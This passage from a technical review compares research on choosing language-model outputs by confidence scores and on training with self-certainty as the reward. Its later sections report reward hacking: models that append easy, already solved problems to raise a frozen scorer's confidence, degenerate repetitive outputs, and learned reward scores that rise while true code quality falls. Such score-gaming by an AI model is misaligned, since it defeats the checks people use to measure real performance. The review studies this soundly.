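where $P_i$ is the score of sample $i$ and both quantities are in standard deviations. With $\rho=0.2$, going from 16 to 64 samples adds only about 0.12 standard deviations of quality, which could easily disappear in the noise of a benchmark. If $\rho$ is negative, quality falls from the second sample onward. The formula never gives a rise followed by a fall, so a real Goodhart curve needs a less simple relationship between score and quality.

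### Self-certainty keeps improving to 64 samples

Kang and colleagues compared five confidence scores on LiveBench-Math: self-certainty, negative perplexity, negative entropy, the chance that two tokens drawn from the same distribution match (based on Gini impurity), and a version of perplexity calculated from entropy. They drew 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied each score to the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and all 64.

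Only self-certainty kept improving accuracy through 32 and 64 samples. After 16 samples, accuracy with the other scores either leveled off or fell in a mild Goodhart curve.

The four scores that stopped improving all have a fixed maximum, and outputs full of tokens the model was almost certain of all score close to it. Self-certainty has no maximum, which might help it distinguish between such outputs.

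The same generator had these accuracies on four benchmarks. CRUXEval asks for the output of short Python programs. The "first answer" column is a baseline that takes the first answer that software can extract.

| Benchmark | First answer | Self-certainty, N = 8 | Self-certainty, larger N |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.7% | 20.9% | 22.0% (N = 32) |
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 87.3% | 88.9% (N = 64) |
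| MATH | 49.1% | 54.6% | 56.7% (N = 64) |
| CRUXEval | 42.9% | 45.4% | 45.8% (N = 64) |

Most of the improvement occurred by N = 8. If accuracy followed the formula for normal scores, the gain over the baseline at N = 64 would be about 1.65 times the gain at N = 8. The measured ratios are 1.3 for GSM8K, 1.4 for MATH and 1.2 for CRUXEval. Some slowing is expected because accuracy can't rise above 100% on any question, but the curves are still flatter than the word "improving" suggests.

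On LiveBench-Math, greedy decoding scored 12.2%, more than 5 points below the score from taking the first extractable answer. So part of the gain over greedy decoding probably comes from discarding outputs with no answer, which any selection rule could do.

On LiveCodeBench, self-certainty also improved with N for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. None of these curves has a fall after the peak.

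### A similar score does worse than a random sample

Kong and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They generated 256 outputs per question, drew random subsets of 64, and returned the output with the highest average confidence. They repeated the draw ten times, and the ± figures give the spread. The last column uses only the final 20% of each output's tokens.

| Generator | Task | Single sample | Whole output | Final 20% |
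|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | LiveCodeBench | 65.7% | 64.5 ± 1.3% | 61.9 ± 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench | 80.2% | 79.0 ± 1.3% | 79.1 ± 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench | 47.8% | **54.9 ± 1.5%** | **53.7 ± 1.6%** |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | LiveCodeBench | 55.3% | 53.2 ± 1.7% | 52.0 ± 1.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT | 76.5% | 68.0 ± 3.1% | 69.3 ± 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | HMMT | 52.6% | 45.3 ± 3.1% | 51.3 ± 4.3% |
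| GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA | 71.8% | 71.7 ± 1.4% | 71.0 ± 1.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | GPQA | 60.5% | 57.8 ± 1.8% | 60.4 ± 1.3% |

Both scores fell below single-sample accuracy in seven of the eight pairs. Three of the losses for the whole-output score are smaller than the spread, and the one for GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA is a tenth of a point. The two losses on HMMT are much larger, at 7 to 8 points, but HMMT has only 30 problems, so each loss equals between two and three problems. The agreement between the two scores adds little evidence, since both come from the same outputs.

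The HMMT loss for GPT-OSS-20B occurred because selecting by confidence passed over correct answers the model had generated. A plain majority vote with the same model reached 92.7% on that contest, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

These figures compare only N = 1 with N = 64, so they can't show whether accuracy rose and then fell, as in a Goodhart curve, or whether the score was harmful from the start. Kong and colleagues plotted curves up to N = 128, which help in some cases. With Qwen3-Next-80B on LiveCodeBench, choosing answers by average confidence or by the final-20% score didn't improve accuracy as samples were added. With GPT-OSS-20B on the same task, choosing by average confidence improved accuracy at first and then lowered it.

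That last curve is the closest published match to a Goodhart curve for a token-probability score. Kong and colleagues call the fall severe, but they report no test of whether it exceeds the noise. Accuracy at N = 64 was only 1.2 points lower than with a single sample, and the size of the fall depends on how high the peak was.

Unfinished outputs didn't cause the fall in accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes reached its limit of 130,000 tokens without finishing, but Kong and colleagues removed those outputs, including any stuck in loops, before comparing the rest. Every selected output was therefore complete.

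One of the reported rises is also doubtful. The paper describes the final-20% score as improving with N for GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA, but accuracy at N = 64 was 71.0%, slightly below the 71.8% for a single sample. Either accuracy dipped at small N and partly recovered, or the change is noise.

Redrawing subsets from one pool makes the results look steadier than they are. When a subset contains 128 of 256 outputs, it includes the pool's top-scoring output half the time, and one of the top three is selected 88% of the time. Ten redraws therefore keep selecting the same few outputs. A fresh pool could have different top scorers, and the ± figures don't include that uncertainty.

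### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious possible explanation is the difference in formulas. Kong and colleagues call their average confidence "self-certainty", but they calculate it from the five most probable tokens at each position, while Kang and colleagues use the whole vocabulary. The two formulas can rank the same outputs in opposite orders, as an example with an invented vocabulary of 1,000 tokens shows.

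| Position | Top token | Next four, each | Other 995, in total | Top-5 confidence | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.7 | **4.6** |
| B | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.0496 | **7.4** | 3.0 |

The top token is equally probable at A and B, so average log-probability is the same for both. At A, the generator gives most of the remaining probability to a few alternatives and almost none to other tokens. At B, it spreads the remaining probability thinly over the whole vocabulary. The top-5 score ranks B higher, while self-certainty ranks A higher.

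Kong and colleagues defend the shortcut by pointing out that the top five tokens hold 93.9% of the probability, measured with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench. But self-certainty counts every token equally, so nearly all of it comes from the tokens that the shortcut drops. Their defense would be a good one for a score that weights tokens by probability.

Kang and colleagues provide a small test of how much the weighting matters. They replaced the uniform distribution in their formula with the actual frequencies of tokens in answers to MATH training problems, which gives common tokens more weight. On MATH the results hardly changed. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 64 fell from 88.6% to 86.4%. But accuracy still rose from N = 8 to N = 64 with both versions, so a change of weights cost some accuracy without producing a decline. (This was a single trial.)

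The formula can't be the whole explanation, because the top-5 score gained 7 points with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. That model and Llama-3.1-8B are both small, which suggests that confidence selection works better with weaker generators, but self-certainty also helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen coder.

Sampling settings don't fully explain which models gained or lost accuracy either. A lower temperature makes odd outputs rarer. Kang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, and so did Kong and colleagues for the DeepSeek model that gained accuracy. Kong and colleagues ran the GPT-OSS models, which lost accuracy, at 1.0. But Qwen3-Next-80B also lost accuracy, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a tighter limit on unlikely tokens than the DeepSeek model.

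Kong and colleagues favor difficulty as the explanation, and their results on rarely solved programming problems support it. On MATH, however, Kang and colleagues found that drawing more samples helped more at higher difficulty levels. These levels describe how hard a problem is meant to be for people, and a small model may still solve a fair share of the problems at the top level. Confidence could still mislead on problems that the generator almost never solves.

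The easiest way to test whether the formula causes the decline would be to score the same GPT-OSS-20B programs with both formulas. If accuracy kept rising with full-vocabulary self-certainty but fell with the top-5 score, the formula would be the cause. If accuracy fell with both, the cause would have to be the generator or the task.

### Search agents and the other published curves

A search agent is a language model that looks up documents over several turns before answering. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) tested confidence on such agents with up to eight runs per question. They used DeepConf's weakest-window score to weight a vote, so their results don't measure confidence selection directly.

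They call one source of false confidence *copy inflation*. Once a document is in the agent's context, words copied from it are easy to predict, whether or not it is the right document. For the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, copied tokens had log-probabilities 0.50 higher on average than other tokens, and in the median run 93% of the content tokens appeared in the documents it had retrieved. Even on questions that all eight runs got wrong, average confidence stayed at 87% of its highest level.

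Copying also makes runs on the same question look alike. Only differences in confidence between runs on the same question can help choose an answer, and these fell from 39% to 20% of the total variation in confidence as the share of copied text grew.

Accuracy still rose with the number of runs. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which models search a fixed set of documents, a single run was right 51.6% of the time, a plain vote over eight runs 62.0%, and the confidence-weighted vote 65.7%. Eight runs are too few to test whether accuracy eventually falls. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, weighting by confidence beat the plain vote in 12, tied in six and lost in two.

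Kook and colleagues did better when they ignored probabilities and weighted each run by the share of words in its written answer that appeared in its best-matching document, which raised accuracy to 71.1%. Confidence probably has other problems here besides copy inflation. Leaving copied tokens out of the confidence score restored the differences between runs, but the score was no better at separating right runs from wrong ones.

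The table shows the curves together, including the one Huang and colleagues measured with total log-probability. "Top-5 confidence" is the average that Kong and colleagues used.

| Source | Score | Generator | Task | Largest N | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Self-certainty | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH, CRUXEval, LiveBench-Math | 64 | Rises |
| Kang and colleagues | Negative perplexity, negative entropy and two others | Llama-3.1-8B | LiveBench-Math | 64 | Levels off or falls after 16 |
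| Kang and colleagues | Self-certainty | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH, middle difficulty | 64 | Rises by less than a point |
| Kong and colleagues | Top-5 confidence | GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench | 128 | Rises, then falls |
| Kong and colleagues | Top-5 confidence, whole output or final 20% | Qwen3-Next-80B | LiveCodeBench | 128 | Doesn't rise |
| Kong and colleagues | Top-5 confidence, final 20% | GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA | 128 | Reported as rising, but no gain at 64 |
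| Kong and colleagues | Consilience | GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench | 128 | Rises |
| Kong and colleagues | Consilience | GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT | 128 | Slight falls, stays above a single sample |
| Huang and colleagues | Total log-probability | Seven models | Six tasks | 50 | Mostly levels off by 10 or 20, sometimes falls |
| Kook and colleagues | DeepConf's weakest window, as a vote weight | Tongyi-DeepResearch | BrowseComp-Plus | 8 | Rises |

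Accuracy follows no typical curve as samples are added. Plateaus and slow rises are more common than a clear peak followed by a fall, and when selection by confidence fails, the score often never helped at any number of samples. Nearly all of these generators have public weights, and none is among the strongest current models. A stronger generator would produce fewer wrong answers, but its confidence would not necessarily rank the remaining ones better.

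### A peak that no single question has

A mix of easy and hard questions can make accuracy rise and then fall under confidence selection, as it can under voting. Suppose that half the questions are easy. On these, half the samples are correct, and correct samples always score higher than wrong ones. On the hard questions, 40% of samples are correct, 58% are wrong but have the same score as the correct ones, and 2% are wrong and have higher scores. If ties are broken at random, accuracy on a hard question with $N$ samples is $0.98^N\times 0.40/0.98$.

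| Samples (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 50% | 94% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Hard questions | 40% | 38% | 30% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Average | 45% | 66% | 65% | 56% | 50% |

The average peaks near N = 7. If nine questions in ten were easy, the peak would move to about N = 10. A value of N tuned on one benchmark could therefore be wrong for another, even with the same generator and score.

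GPT-OSS-20B's curve on LiveCodeBench could be a case of this. The model solves about 80% of the problems with one sample, so quick gains on problems it usually solves could hide a steady loss on the rest until the gains run out. Grouping the problems by how often the generator solves them and plotting a curve for each group would test this. Kong and colleagues report accuracy by difficulty group, but their table doesn't break these results down by N.

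### How this differs from selection by a reward model

Experiments with reward models have applied much stronger selection than those with confidence. The confidence curves stop at N = 128 or earlier, and at N = 128 the divergence from ordinary sampling is at most 3.9 nats. Gao and colleagues used reward models with N up to 60,000, where the divergence is 10 nats. A confidence curve that is flat at 128 samples could still fall at larger N.

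Reddy M and Karmakar give an example of a late turn from rising to falling. The task was to find a four-step program built from a set of six arithmetic operations, and running a program showed exactly how good it was. They trained a simple scorer on counts of operations and pairs of operations, and it did not run any programs.

As the learned scorer chose from more programs, the score of its top choice kept rising, but the true result rose from 0.079 to a peak near N = 512 and then fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048. A test that stopped at N = 128 would have missed the fall. Choosing by running the programs reached 0.831. When the test was repeated with about 10 billion possible programs, the learned scorer's true result leveled off and had not declined by N = 4,096.

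A separate scorer also makes errors that the generator doesn't. It may give a high score to a strange output that the generator produces once in a thousand samples, and that output gets selected only when N is large. Confidence, however, comes from the same probabilities that produced the answer. If the generator gives high probability to the wrong answer 112 for 17 × 6, then 112 will be common among the samples and have high confidence, so a few samples are enough for it to be selected.

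For total log-probability, this link between score and frequency is exact. An output with a score of $s$ has probability $e^s$, so $N$ samples contain $Ne^s$ copies of it on average. A high-scoring output therefore can't be rare. This rules out the strange, rare winners that a reward model can wrongly score highly, but a wrong answer can still win if the model gives it high probability. The link is looser for average log-probability and for self-certainty, because a long output can be extremely improbable as a whole and still have a high score per token.

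Shared errors should therefore lower accuracy while N is still small, often to below that of a single sample, whereas a separate scorer's errors may not show until N is large. The HMMT results fit this pattern, but two or three problems are weak evidence for it.

In both kinds of selection, the generator doesn't change in response to the score, so it can't learn to write outputs that exploit the score. But selection still isn't safe. Reddy M and Karmakar prompted a model to write code that would win higher grades from an AI judge, and the grades didn't go up. Picking from samples that weren't written to win over the judge was enough to produce gaps of 0.53 between judged and actual results.

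### When training can adapt to the score

Training removes that protection, because the generator's outputs change to earn a higher score. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models with their own self-certainty as the only reward. Their method, Intuitor, is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the check for a correct answer. In a group of outputs with self-certainties $u_1,\dots,u_G$, the update for output $i$ has the weight

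$$\hat A_i=\frac{u_i-\mathrm{mean}(u)}{\mathrm{std}(u)}.$$

This training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4% to 61.2% without an answer key, close to the 63.6% that ordinary GRPO reached with one. On LiveCodeBench, which wasn't part of the training, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while ordinary GRPO ended at 8.5%. These accuracies are for greedy decoding, so they show that the model's usual answer improved, but not whether choosing among many samples by confidence would work better after training.

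Other ways of using the same score failed. When Zhao and colleagues maximized self-certainty directly, as an ordinary training loss, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The gradient of the expected score shows why the two methods differ:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E_{o\sim\pi}[u(o)]=\mathbb E\big[u(o)\,\nabla\log\pi(o)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\nabla u(o)\big].$$

The left-hand term makes the generator $\pi$ write high-scoring outputs $o$ more often, and the right-hand term makes it more certain about text it has already written. Intuitor uses a version of the left-hand term, and the weights don't change if every output in the group becomes more certain by the same amount. Directly maximizing the score uses the right-hand term, which the generator can increase by pushing the probabilities of unlikely tokens closer to zero, without getting better at solving problems.

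Accuracy also collapsed when a frozen copy of the original model calculated the reward. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer. This easy text was very predictable to the frozen model, so self-certainty rose while accuracy fell. When the model being trained scored its own outputs instead, training stayed stable.

Zhao and colleagues' results with larger models cast doubt on their conclusion that a scorer which changes along with the generator prevents this kind of exploitation. With the original settings, training Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B broke down almost immediately, even though each model scored its own outputs. The 7B model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, much like the outputs that had exploited the frozen scorer. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per problem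 made training stable, so stability depends on more than which model does the scoring.

Other confidence scores made worse rewards:

| Reward | Generator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | Qwen2.5-3B | Outputs shrink and accuracy drops quickly |
| Average log-probability | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Outputs grow too long and accuracy falls |
| Negative entropy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | The same character over and over, whatever the prompt |
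| Negative entropy | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy peaks about as high as with self-certainty, then steadily declines |

The formula printed for the entropy reward has the opposite sign, but the results fit a reward for low entropy. The failures match the kinds of output these scores favor in selection. Selection can pick such an output only if one happens to be sampled, whereas training makes them more common with every update.

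The last row is close to a Goodhart curve, with training steps in place of samples. But a fall during training doesn't prove that the model exploited the score, because accuracy also got much worse when Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with random rewards.

Rewarding low entropy can improve reasoning even without an answer key, as two other groups cited by Zhao and colleagues found in 2025. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the starting model matters, since Qwen2.5-1.5B already repeated itself a lot before training and the reward made the repetition worse. Other researchers, cited by Kong and colleagues, reward high entropy in addition to correct answers, to keep the model exploring different solutions. Lower entropy during training is therefore not a reliable sign of better reasoning, even when it accompanies an early improvement.

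Checking a reward against real results seems to help it stay reliable. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training with less human input, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards become easier to exploit the less they depend on independent evidence. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this with a learned reward model for code. With the model frozen during GRPO training, its scores rose while the true reward, measured by running the code, fell by 90%. When they refitted the model with results from running 10% of the programs, the true reward ended up six times as high as with the frozen model. Updating it with an AI judge's assessments, at the same cost, worked less well.
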